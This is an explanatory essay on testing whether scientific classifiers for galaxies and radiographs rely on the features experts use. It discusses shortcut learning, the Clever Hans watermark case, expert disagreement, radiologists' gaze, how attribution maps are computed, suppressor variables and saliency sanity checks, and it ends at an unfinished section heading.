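# Checking whether a scientific classifier relies on the features that experts use

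## What the check is meant to show

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Astronomers use classifiers to sort galaxies by shape and to pick out supernovae among the many points of light that change from night to night, and doctors use them on chest radiographs and photographs of skin lesions. Specialists can sort most of these things by eye and can usually name the features they use. So a scientist who adopts a classifier often wants to know both how often it is right and whether its answers depend on those same features.

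To check whether a classifier relies on the features that experts use, researchers usually map the parts of the input that influenced its answer and compare them with the parts that experts say they use. Concluding from a match that the classifier relies on the same features as the experts requires several further premises.

### What accuracy measures

A trained classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit the correct answers on a set of labelled examples, so nobody writes the classifier's rules by hand. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of weights, and the resulting rule is spread over all of them, so a person learns very little about it by reading the weights.

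Researchers split their data at random before training to find out whether the rule works on new examples. They tune the weights on one part, the training set, and hold out the rest as the test set. Held-out accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right. A low value reveals overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones of the same kind.

Testing on a random split can miss a classifier's reliance on the wrong feature, because any regularity that runs through the training set also runs through the test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate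 the two groups, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three work well on a test set with the same layout, so the test score doesn't show which one the network learned. It had learned position, and it did no better than guessing when the stars and moons were moved around.

A rule like this is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the test data because of an incidental correlation. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* distinguishes this problem from overfitting in programs for finding the mutations that drive cancer. A confounding pattern in the data can raise both the training and test scores while the model captures nothing of the biological mechanism. According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), even models with billions of parameters,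 trained on vast and varied data, learn features that are irrelevant to the task.

### The horse and the watermark

The best-known real case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing twenty kinds of object. One is a deep neural network, and the other is a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches and separates the classes with a linear boundary.

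The network and the older Fisher vector classifier did almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 81.60% and 80.45%. Average precision is 100% when every picture with a horse ranks above every picture without one. The network led by much more over all twenty classes, 72.12% to 59.99%, so horses looked like one of the Fisher vector classifier's strengths.

A heatmap marks the pixels that contributed most to a classifier's answer. In the network's heatmaps, the marked pixels lay on the horse and its rider. In those of the Fisher vector classifier, they lay mainly in the lower left corner of certain pictures, over a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried such a watermark, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing. The watermark is an artefact, which means that it correlates with the class but comes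 from how people collected or processed the data, not from the phenomenon itself.

A heatmap alone would have left room for doubt, so the researchers edited the pictures. When they removed the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. Many of the other horse pictures came from show-jumping events, where the classifier relied largely on the hurdles, so the horses themselves contributed comparatively little to its score of 80%.

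Lapuschkin and colleagues call such models "Clever Hans predictors", after a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, posed sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse with numbers written on cards. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Onlookers who had not learned of the movement never noticed it, even when they watched closely.

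A test that hides a feature from an image classifier can mislead if the feature is not fully hidden. This problem arose in the experiments with Hans. Von Osten first supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 trials with them nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Pfungst remarks that anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signal.

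### Reliance, criteria and maps

Pfungst showed reliance on the head movement, and the edited photographs showed reliance on the watermark. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with everything else the same, changes the model's output. This definition refers only to the model's behaviour, not to how it works inside. It can also be used to cast doubt on a claim that a model relies on a particular feature. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites an experiment on chest radiographs in which some classifiers for COVID-19 performed just as well with the lungs hidden, which suggests that they relied on something other than disease in the lungs.

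An expert criterion is a feature or rule that specialists use to assign a class. For instance, they class a spiral galaxy as barred if a straight band of stars runs through its centre. A specialist can outline that band on an image, and researchers can then compare the outline with a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image affected the classifier's output.

The map is normally an attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map. It is an array that scores each element of the input for its contribution to one prediction. The elements are pixels in an image, time steps in a recording or wavelengths in a spectrum. Different methods of computing the scores can give noticeably different maps for the same prediction. Some researchers use an attention map instead. Certain networks multiply their internal features by a weight at each position, and an attention map displays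 those weights.

With any kind of map, researchers can summarise the comparison in an agreement score, which measures how closely an explanation matches an expert criterion. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a similar but simpler score by dividing the average score of the positively scored pixels outside the box around an object by the average for those inside it. A high value meant that the classifier relied heavily on the surroundings. For most classes, the network's value was much lower than that of the Fisher vector classifier. However, the boxes mark only where the object is and don't show how a person recognises it.

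It matters which quality of an explanation an agreement score measures. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that many researchers had conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a person, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper mentions systems that learn from human-written explanations to produce text justifying a model's answers. This text may sound convincing, but nothing in the method ties it to what the model did.

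In their invented example, a tool highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached its answers. So even a measured benefit to users is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

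Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out answers that people mark up in advance, since these record what a model ought to use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise lists overlap with passages highlighted by human annotators as a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

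A score for how well a heatmap agrees with an expert's outline is the same sort of measure. On its own, it shows only that the map looks right to a specialist, but the scientist wants to know which features the classifier uses. In the watermark case, the Fisher vector heatmap looked absurd, yet the edited pictures confirmed that the classifier relied on the watermark. A method that highlighted the horse instead would have scored better and hidden that reliance.

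### The argument behind the check

Getting from a map that looks right to a claim about the model takes an argument, and it helps to have a case in mind. Suppose that astronomers train a classifier to recognise barred galaxies. They ask specialists to outline the bars, compute attribution maps, and find that the high scores fall largely inside the outlines. They would like to conclude that the classifier recognises barred galaxies by the bar, as the specialists do. The match supports that conclusion if five things hold:

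1. The researchers have captured the experts' criterion correctly.
2. The map shows what the model's output depends on.
3. The overlap is larger than simpler causes would produce.
4. The model uses the same property of the region as the expert does.
5. The model does not also depend on an artefact that the comparison misses.

If one of these premises is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the astronomers lose their reason for believing it. For example, a classifier can rely on the bar even if the map is worthless. The premises are also largely separate. Good evidence for one may have no bearing on the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

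Evidence for the criterion has to come from the specialists. Several of them would need to outline the same galaxies independently, without having seen the classifier's maps, and their outlines would need to agree. It would also help to know that the outlined feature determines their labels in practice, since people do not always sort by the rule they state. One could test this by covering the bar in some images and asking them to classify the galaxies again.

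Specialists cannot settle whether the map is faithful, meaning whether it shows what the output depends on. The standard test is erasure. If the map is faithful, deleting the highest-scoring parts of the input should change the output, and deleting the lowest-scoring parts should leave it the same. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures that generalise this idea. Comprehensiveness is the effect on the model of removing the high-scoring parts, and sufficiency is the effect of supplying only those parts. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be faithful for every model and every input, and they ask for faithfulness to be measured in degrees. The evidence therefore has to come from this classifier and images like these, even if the method has a good record elsewhere.

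The third premise needs a score for comparison. Suppose every image in the collection has its galaxy in the middle. The bar then crosses the middle too, where the galaxy is brightest. A map that only followed brightness would overlap with the outlines, and a plain blob in the centre of the frame might as well. The score that such maps reach without using the expert criterion is the null baseline. Researchers have to estimate it and show that the real maps score clearly higher.

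Even a faithful map with a high score gives only a location, and one location holds many properties. A bar has a length, a shape, a brightness and a colour, and a classifier that responds to its colour could produce much the same map as one that responds to its shape. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Standard networks label it an elephant because they rely on texture and largely ignore the outline, even though both are in the same place in the picture. To support the fourth premise, an experimenter has to change one property inside the region while keeping the others fixed, for example by altering the bar's shape but not its colour, and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

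The fifth premise is hard to support because it is a negative claim. Artefacts can lie inside the region that the expert examines. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) refers to networks that "detected" cancer from staining patterns particular to a laboratory or scanner, and a stain colours the same tissue that a pathologist examines.

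Researchers can test how an artefact affects a classifier by adding one to the data. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to every recording labelled "happy" in a collection of emotional speech. The classifier's AUC for that class (the chance that it ranks a random happy recording above a random recording with another label) rose from 0.761 to 0.943. Because the researchers had added the coughs themselves, they knew what the classifier was probably relying on and could check whether an explanation method pointed to it.

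With ordinary data, nobody has a list of the ways in which the classes differ because of how people collected them. Researchers have to look for these differences, remove each one they find, and test the classifier on data from elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

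Looking through the maps by eye is a weaker safeguard. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used a neural network as the sound counterpart to the watermark classifier, but it was also flawed. For pictures of aeroplanes, it relied partly on the padding that the researchers had added to make the images square, which was mostly plain blue for that class. They had inspected heatmaps for all twenty classes without noticing the problem, and found it only when a program sorted the maps into groups.

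## What counts as an expert criterion

To compare a classifier with experts, researchers first have to record the experts' knowledge in a form a computer can use. They may ask specialists to outline a region or fill in a checklist, track their eye movements, measure a quantity that matters to them, or take a written rule from a manual. Any of these records can misrepresent the experts' criterion, because each leaves something out, specialists disagree with one another, and they may be wrong about which features they use.

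### Forms of record

An outline is the easiest record to compare with a heatmap because both refer to places in the same image. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (2022), Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues describe chest radiographs on which radiologists drew an ellipse around each abnormality. The ellipse shows the abnormality's location and rough size, but not which property made the radiologist suspicious or whether the radiologist compared the area with the other lung.

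A measurement records a property rather than a place. For *Automated Morphological Classification of APM Galaxies by Supervised Artificial Neural Networks*, Naim, Lahav and colleagues (1995) wrote software that measured the size of a galaxy's central bulge and counted its spiral arms. These measurements are repeatable, and an experimenter can check how a classifier's output varies with each one. But what the software counts as an arm may differ from what an astronomer would, and a list of measurements doesn't show how much weight the astronomer gives to each.

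Specialists who fill in a checklist make these judgements themselves. *A Comprehensive Examination of the Optical Morphologies of 719 Isolated Galaxies* (2019) mentions a galaxy catalogue whose makers coded 16 characteristics of each galaxy as numbers. A checklist shows which features a specialist saw but not which of them decided the class, and it misses any feature its designers left out. The REFLACX team first listed "mass" and "nodule" separately and then merged them, so their checklist no longer recorded the difference.

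A written rule can include conditions and comparisons that nobody could draw, but people still have to interpret its words. Astronomers give spiral galaxies a luminosity class from I, for strong and well-developed arms, to V, for very weak ones, but the rule doesn't specify how strong an arm must be to count as strong. In *A Comparative Study of Morphological Classifications of APM Galaxies*, Naim, Lahav and colleagues compared the classes that Harold Corwin and Sidney van den Bergh gave to the same 227 galaxies. The two astronomers typically differed by about half a class, but Corwin put far more galaxies in the middle of the scale.

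Eye tracking requires no judgement from specialists beyond their ordinary work. It can record glances they would never mention, but not the reasons for them. The main scientific examples come from radiology.

### How far experts agree

The same comparison of galaxy classifications shows how much experts can differ even on identical images. Six astronomers independently classified 831 galaxies from photographic plates, using the revised Hubble scale, which runs from −6 for compact elliptical galaxies, through the spirals, to 11 for compact irregular ones. The root-mean-square difference between two astronomers' classifications ranged from 1.3 to 2.1 types, depending on the pair, and was 1.8 overall. Pairs agreed on more than 80% of galaxies only if differences of up to two types counted as agreement.

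All six astronomers gave the same type to only eight galaxies. In *Galaxies, Human Eyes and Artificial Neural Networks*, Lahav, Naim and colleagues describe this as less than 1% of the 831. But only 354 galaxies received a type from all six, so the fairer figure is about 2%. The types given to one galaxy, NGC 3962, ranged from −5 (elliptical) to 0 (on the border between lenticular and spiral).

Some of the disagreement came from the images, because many of the plates were overexposed, which hid detail in the bulge. When Corwin and Gérard de Vaucouleurs also classified lower-resolution prints, the dispersion between their classifications rose from 1.5 to 1.8. Naim and colleagues also suggest that astronomers accept the same criteria but weight them differently.

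Training seems to matter too. The two pairs in closest agreement, Corwin with Ronald Buta and Corwin with de Vaucouleurs, belonged to the same "school", and Lahav and colleagues conclude that systematic training can reduce the scatter. So a criterion may be shared within a school but not across the whole field. A classifier trained on one school's labels could agree well with that school's members and still disagree with other astronomers.

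After the five REFLACX radiologists had all read the same 59 radiographs, they tried to improve their agreement by meeting to discuss the cases with the worst disagreements. They also received written instructions before reading another 50. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 1 being perfect and 0 the amount expected by chance. It rose from 0.36 to 0.50 for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, but fell from 0.34 to 0.25 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The standard errors were 0.05 to 0.08, so neither change is clear evidence that the meeting helped or harmed.

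Disagreement among experts limits how closely a model can match any one of them. Naim and colleagues assumed that each astronomer's type for a galaxy is the consensus type plus an independent error, so the square of the dispersion between two astronomers is the sum of the squares of their individual errors. From this, they estimated individual errors of 1.0 to 1.5 types. Even a model that always gave the consensus type would differ from a single astronomer by that much.

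A model can, however, agree with an expert more closely than two experts agree with each other. Two astronomers with errors of 1.3 types each would differ from each other by about 1.8, while the ideal model would differ from either of them by only 1.3. A model that differed from one astronomer by much less than 1.3 would have learned that person's habits as well as the shared criterion. The same reasoning applies to agreement scores for regions, since no heatmap can match every specialist's outline if the outlines differ.

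Naim and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of these galaxies and compared its answers with the experts' mean type. Its error was 1.8 types, which they describe as comparable to the overall dispersion between the experts. This comparison somewhat favors the network, because a mean of several opinions varies less than a single opinion. If the experts' errors were independent, a typical expert would differ from the mean of the other five by only about 1.4 types. When Lahav and colleagues trained and tested the network on each astronomer's labels separately, the dispersion between the network and the astronomer was 1.9 to 2.3 types, slightly more than between two astronomers.

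A network can also match experts' labels without using their criteria. Naim and colleagues mention an earlier network that sorted galaxies into five broad classes and agreed with the experts on 64% of them, roughly as often as experts agree with each other. Its inputs included measurements of colour and surface brightness. Astronomers who classify by eye usually judge a galaxy's shape on a photographic plate, so the agreement was no evidence that the network used the same criteria.

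### Where radiologists look

In *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021) tracked one radiologist's gaze as he read and dictated reports on 1,083 radiographs, divided equally among pneumonia, congestive heart failure and normal cases. They told him only that the patients came from an emergency department. He mentioned pneumonia and heart failure much less often than the radiologists who wrote the original hospital reports, who had access to clinical information, but his descriptions of visible signs, such as lung opacities, were consistent with theirs. This suggests that part of the criterion for pneumonia lies outside the image, so a heatmap cannot show it.

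The REFLACX dataset contains 3,032 readings of 2,616 radiographs by five radiologists. An eye tracker sampled their gaze 1,000 times a second while they dictated, and software recorded the time of each word. Afterwards, the radiologists chose abnormalities from a list and drew ellipses around them. To test how well gaze locates an abnormality, the researchers made a map of each reading by placing a blurred spot wherever the gaze rested, with more weight for longer looks.

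The average correlation between these maps and the ellipses was 0.380. An average gaze map, adjusted only to the position of each patient's chest, reached 0.326, so most of the match came from where radiologists usually look on any chest radiograph. Timing added some information, since radiologists were most likely to be looking at an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they named it.

Radiologists' scanning routines can also make their gaze look more informative than it is. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) compared the gaze of five radiologists on 41 radiographs and found average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. It cites these correlations as evidence of consistent inspection patterns and uses gaze to train a model. But radiologists who scanned every chest in the same order could produce such correlations without agreeing on what mattered in a particular image.

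In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) compared each radiologist's gaze map with the average map of the other four on 91 radiographs. The correlation was 0.632, but a plain outline of the lung region scored 0.637. When the researchers subtracted each map's correlation with the usual gaze pattern, the radiologists' score fell to 0.028. The best heatmaps from a classifier scored 0.029, and the researchers concluded that such maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's does. But a random map scores 0 on this measure, so the radiologists' score is a very weak standard for the heatmaps to match.

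Even a perfect record of a radiologist's gaze would not show which regions affected the diagnosis. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues point out that radiologists look at many places to check for abnormalities, whereas a heatmap should mark the areas where a change would greatly affect the classifier's output.

People can also look straight at something without registering it. For *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Drew, Vo and Wolfe asked radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. All of them saw it when the researchers showed them the image again, according to the Association for Psychological Science's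 *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*.

Ignoring a gorilla isn't necessarily a fault when looking for nodules, because the gorilla is irrelevant to the task. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a print, and they attribute this to the analysts' skill at filtering out irrelevant information. A gaze map can't distinguish a region that informed the expert's decision from one that the expert looked at for just as long but ignored. Hiding or altering a region would show whether it informed the decision.

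### Whether specialists know their own cues

Specialists may be unable to report accurately which features they use. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In the evidence they reviewed, people were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced them, or knew about it but did not realise that it had affected their response. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a response by judging what would be a plausible cause of it. They therefore expect explanations to be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise.

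An astronomer who classes a galaxy as barred because it has an obvious bar would probably explain the decision correctly. If an overexposed plate influenced the decision, the same astronomer might not notice and would still cite the textbook criterion. In the terms Jacovi and Goldberg apply to models, that explanation would be plausible but not faithful.

Other psychologists challenged both the evidence and the argument. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the argument relied on inappropriate statistical tests and an incorrect definition of causality, and took a form that no evidence could refute. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) describes the review as selective and argues that the data could reflect demand characteristics, which are cues that lead participants to behave as they think the researcher expects.

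These objections weaken the claim that people have almost no insight into their own judgements, but they don't show that specialists' accounts are complete. The debate is about people in general, so it can't settle how well a trained astronomer or radiologist reports the cues they use to identify a particular class.

Specialists' labels can reveal habits that the specialists might not mention. In the galaxy comparison, van den Bergh tended to use main types such as E, S0 and Sb and avoid the intermediate ones. He and de Vaucouleurs also preferred to classify larger galaxies that were closer to face-on. The researchers found these patterns by counting labels and comparing them with the galaxies' measured sizes and shapes.

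### Criteria that have no outline

Some criteria compare parts of an image, so they don't correspond to a single region. A galaxy has rotational symmetry if it looks the same after half a turn, which depends on how each part compares with the part opposite. Radiologists commonly regard a heart as enlarged if it is more than half as wide as the chest, and an outline of the heart gives only one of those widths. A heatmap that covered the heart would be consistent with the classifier using this criterion, but equally consistent with it using the heart's brightness. Outlining the chest as well would not help, because almost any heatmap would overlap with that outline.

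The absence of a feature is an even harder criterion, because experts may mean different things by it. Van den Bergh labelled a spiral or lenticular galaxy as unbarred if he could not see a bar. Buta, Corwin and de Vaucouleurs used that label only if they were convinced that there was no bar. Naim and colleagues report that, of the galaxies each expert classified, van den Bergh labelled 74.5% as unbarred, while the other three labelled between 7.5% and 17.7% that way. A classifier trained on van den Bergh's labels might do well partly by recognising images too blurred to show a bar.

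An unbarred galaxy has no obvious region for a heatmap to highlight. High scores in the centre might mean that a bar there would have changed the answer, or that the classifier relies on the brightness of the bulge. To tell which, researchers can add a bar to the image, leave the bulge unchanged, and check whether the classifier still labels the galaxy as unbarred.

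## How attribution maps are made, and whether they are faithful

Even if specialists agree on where a galaxy's bar is, researchers can't learn anything about the classifier by comparing the specialists' outlines with a heatmap unless the heatmap is faithful. The many methods for computing heatmaps measure different things, so a map that is accurate for one question about a classifier can mislead anyone who uses it to answer another.

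### Six ways to compute a map

A classifier turns an input x, such as an image with n pixels, into a score f(x) for a class. An attribution method takes the classifier and the image and gives each pixel j a number aⱼ.

A toy classifier can show how the methods differ. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, measure how clearly each end of a galaxy's bar stands out, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (clear). Its output is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and an output of 1 means "barred", so one clear end is enough. Suppose both ends are clear in one galaxy, so the output is 1.

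The simplest method is the plain gradient:

aⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ

The gradient for pixel j measures how fast the output changes when that pixel changes very slightly. In the toy example, both gradients are zero, because dimming one end a little leaves the output at its cap. Researchers call this saturation. A zero gradient therefore doesn't mean the classifier doesn't use the pixel.

Gradient maps of photographs often look grainy. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by adding random noise gᵢ to the image N times and averaging the gradients:

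aⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂f(x + gᵢ)/∂xⱼ

The result is the sensitivity averaged over images close to the original. In the toy example, this average is still zero unless the noise is strong enough to bring x₁ + x₂ below 1.

Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any feature, usually a black image. The method fades the image in from the baseline, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change:

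aⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dt

The pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the classifier's outputs for the image and the baseline. This property is known as completeness. As the two ends of the bar fade in together, the output rises to 1 when each is at half strength and then stays there, so each end scores 0.5. The choice of baseline can change the map a great deal. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the classifier depends on a dark lane of dust there.

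Grad-CAM uses the network's internal features instead of its pixels. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter in its last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid Aₖ of the places where it responded. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight wₖ, which is the average gradient of the output with respect to the grid's cells. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets any negative totals to zero:

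map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

The map shows roughly where the image contains features that raise the class score. It leaves out evidence against the class, and its grid may be too coarse to separate a narrow bar from the bulge around it.

Occlusion is the most direct method. It replaces a region j with something neutral, such as a grey patch, and measures the drop in the output:

aⱼ = f(x) − f(x with region j replaced)

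Hiding one end of the toy bar leaves the output at 1, so each end scores zero. Hiding both ends lowers the output to 0, so the scores depend on the size of the patch.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A pixel's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the output when it joins a group G of other pixels:

aⱼ = Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(G ∪ {j}) − v(G) ]

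The sum runs over every group that leaves out pixel j, |G| is the number of pixels in the group, and v(G) is the output when only those pixels are present. The result is the average change in output when pixel j is added, taken over every possible order of adding the pixels. In the toy example, whichever end is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. An image with n pixels has 2ⁿ groups, far too many to try. SHAP, the best-known way of applying Shapley values to classifiers, therefore uses approximations such as sampling groups or hiding whole blocks of pixels.

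An image classifier can't run with pixels missing, so v(G) needs a rule for filling the gaps. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) lists three common rules. The simplest uses a fixed value. Another uses random values from other images, which can produce pictures unlike any real one. The third draws values that fit the visible pixels, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that this can give large scores to completely irrelevant inputs. If a pixel that the classifier ignores always matches one that it uses, seeing the ignored pixel improves the guess about the other, so the ignored pixel gets credit.

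If a classifier is a weighted sum of its pixels, the methods hardly differ. The gradient and SmoothGrad give each pixel's weight wⱼ, while integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values give wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) if they use the same baseline. In the toy example, they disagree because of the cap. Scores of 0 and 0.5 are both correct there, because the output doesn't depend on either end alone but does depend on at least one of them being clear.

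### When a region carries no class information

A faithful map can highlight a region that carries no information about the class. Let s be the signal that separates two classes, equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other, and let d be background that has nothing to do with the class. A classifier receives two inputs:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

x₂ alone gives no information about the class, and x₁ alone is unreliable if the background is strong. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so a classifier that computes x₁ − x₂ is always right. Its gradient is 1 with respect to x₁ and −1 with respect to x₂, so a heatmap that ignores signs marks both inputs equally strongly.

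The other methods give similar results. If s is 1 and d is 10, the inputs are 11 and 10. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give 11 to x₁ and −10 to x₂. The scores add up to 1, the correct output, but almost all of their magnitude comes from background that cancels out.

Astronomers do the same subtraction when they measure a faint star. The light in a small circle around the star includes the glow of the sky, so they measure the sky in a ring with no star in it and subtract that. A network trained to recognise faint transient events might learn to do this too, and its heatmap would then mark a ring of apparently empty sky. If specialists had outlined only the star, the agreement score would be low and the ring would look like a shortcut, even though the network was handling the background as a specialist would.

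Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) raised the problem for brain researchers, who often interpreted the weights of linear models as maps of where the brain carried out a task. A sensor that picks up only noise can receive a large weight because it helps cancel the noise in other sensors.

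*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how a range of explanation methods behave in a more general version of this example, where the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. It shows that gradients, SHAP and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So does LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. Keeping only the highest scores doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative input. For example, if x₂ recorded the background at a third of its strength, the classifier would have to multiply it by three before subtracting it.

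Whether these results count against the methods depends on what a map is for. Wilming and colleagues call an input important only if it has a statistical association with the class, and x₂ has none. But the premise about faithful maps concerns which inputs the classifier relies on. The classifier relies on x₂, because changing x₂ while keeping x₁ the same changes the output. A map that highlights x₂ is faithful in this sense, so a highlighted region doesn't necessarily contain evidence about the class.

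Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues proposed one that replaces each input's weight with the covariance between that input and the classifier's output. Here the output is s, which varies with x₁ but is unrelated to x₂, so only x₁ gets a score. This is useful for finding where the class signal lies. But the method would also give a score to an input that the classifier ignored, as long as that input varied with s, so it can't replace a map of reliance.

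It is unclear how often suppressors distort maps of real images. The 2023 derivations cover a linear problem with two inputs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which tested explanation methods on artificial data, acknowledges that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. It recommends that researchers run simulations with realistic data from their own field. An astronomer, for example, could add a known sky background to simulated galaxies.

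### Randomising the network

Some attribution maps barely change when the classifier does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and computed the maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays nearly the same can't be showing what the trained network learned.

They began at the output end of Inception v3, a network trained on everyday photographs, and worked back in 17 steps until no trained weights remained. They also tested smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. After each step, they measured how similar the new map was to the original, using rank correlation (which compares the order of the scores) and other measures of visual similarity.

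The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map, did too. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), both methods had performed well on other measures of explanation quality.

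For integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation between the sizes of the scores stayed high, and the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible. This happens because the method multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a bright pixel tends to get a large score and a black pixel gets none, even if the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues found that this effect is particularly strong when most of the picture is black. Many galaxy images are mostly black, so a map from an untrained network could trace the galaxy and score well against a specialist's outline, especially if the researcher dropped the signs before comparing the two.

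In a second experiment, the team shuffled the labels of the training examples and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on test examples, because the training labels were unrelated to the pictures. Gradient maps again changed greatly. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, which could easily have convinced someone looking for a sensible explanation.

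The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues show how an untrained network can produce such a map. In a network with one layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter positions around it are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform part of the image, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge visible in the map.

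One reply to these results is that even a random network's architecture favours certain image structures. Adebayo and colleagues accept this, and say that a map which ignores the weights might still be useful to someone studying the architecture. Such a map doesn't help a scientist who wants to know what a particular classifier learned. Other researchers responded by changing the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified both the product of gradient and input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The standard LRP map of a bird kept its shape through several rounds of randomisation, while the modified version lost much of it.

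The test's result can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a combination of SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation to several networks that locate objects in photographs, and singled out one of them as failing. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test on their own network, even if the method has done well on others.

The randomisation test can show that a map is unrelated to what the network learned, but it can't show that the map describes this correctly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low correlations between a new image classifier's maps before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a program that used the weights only to generate random noise would also pass easily, because it would produce a different map for every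 set of weights.

### Deleting what the map highlights

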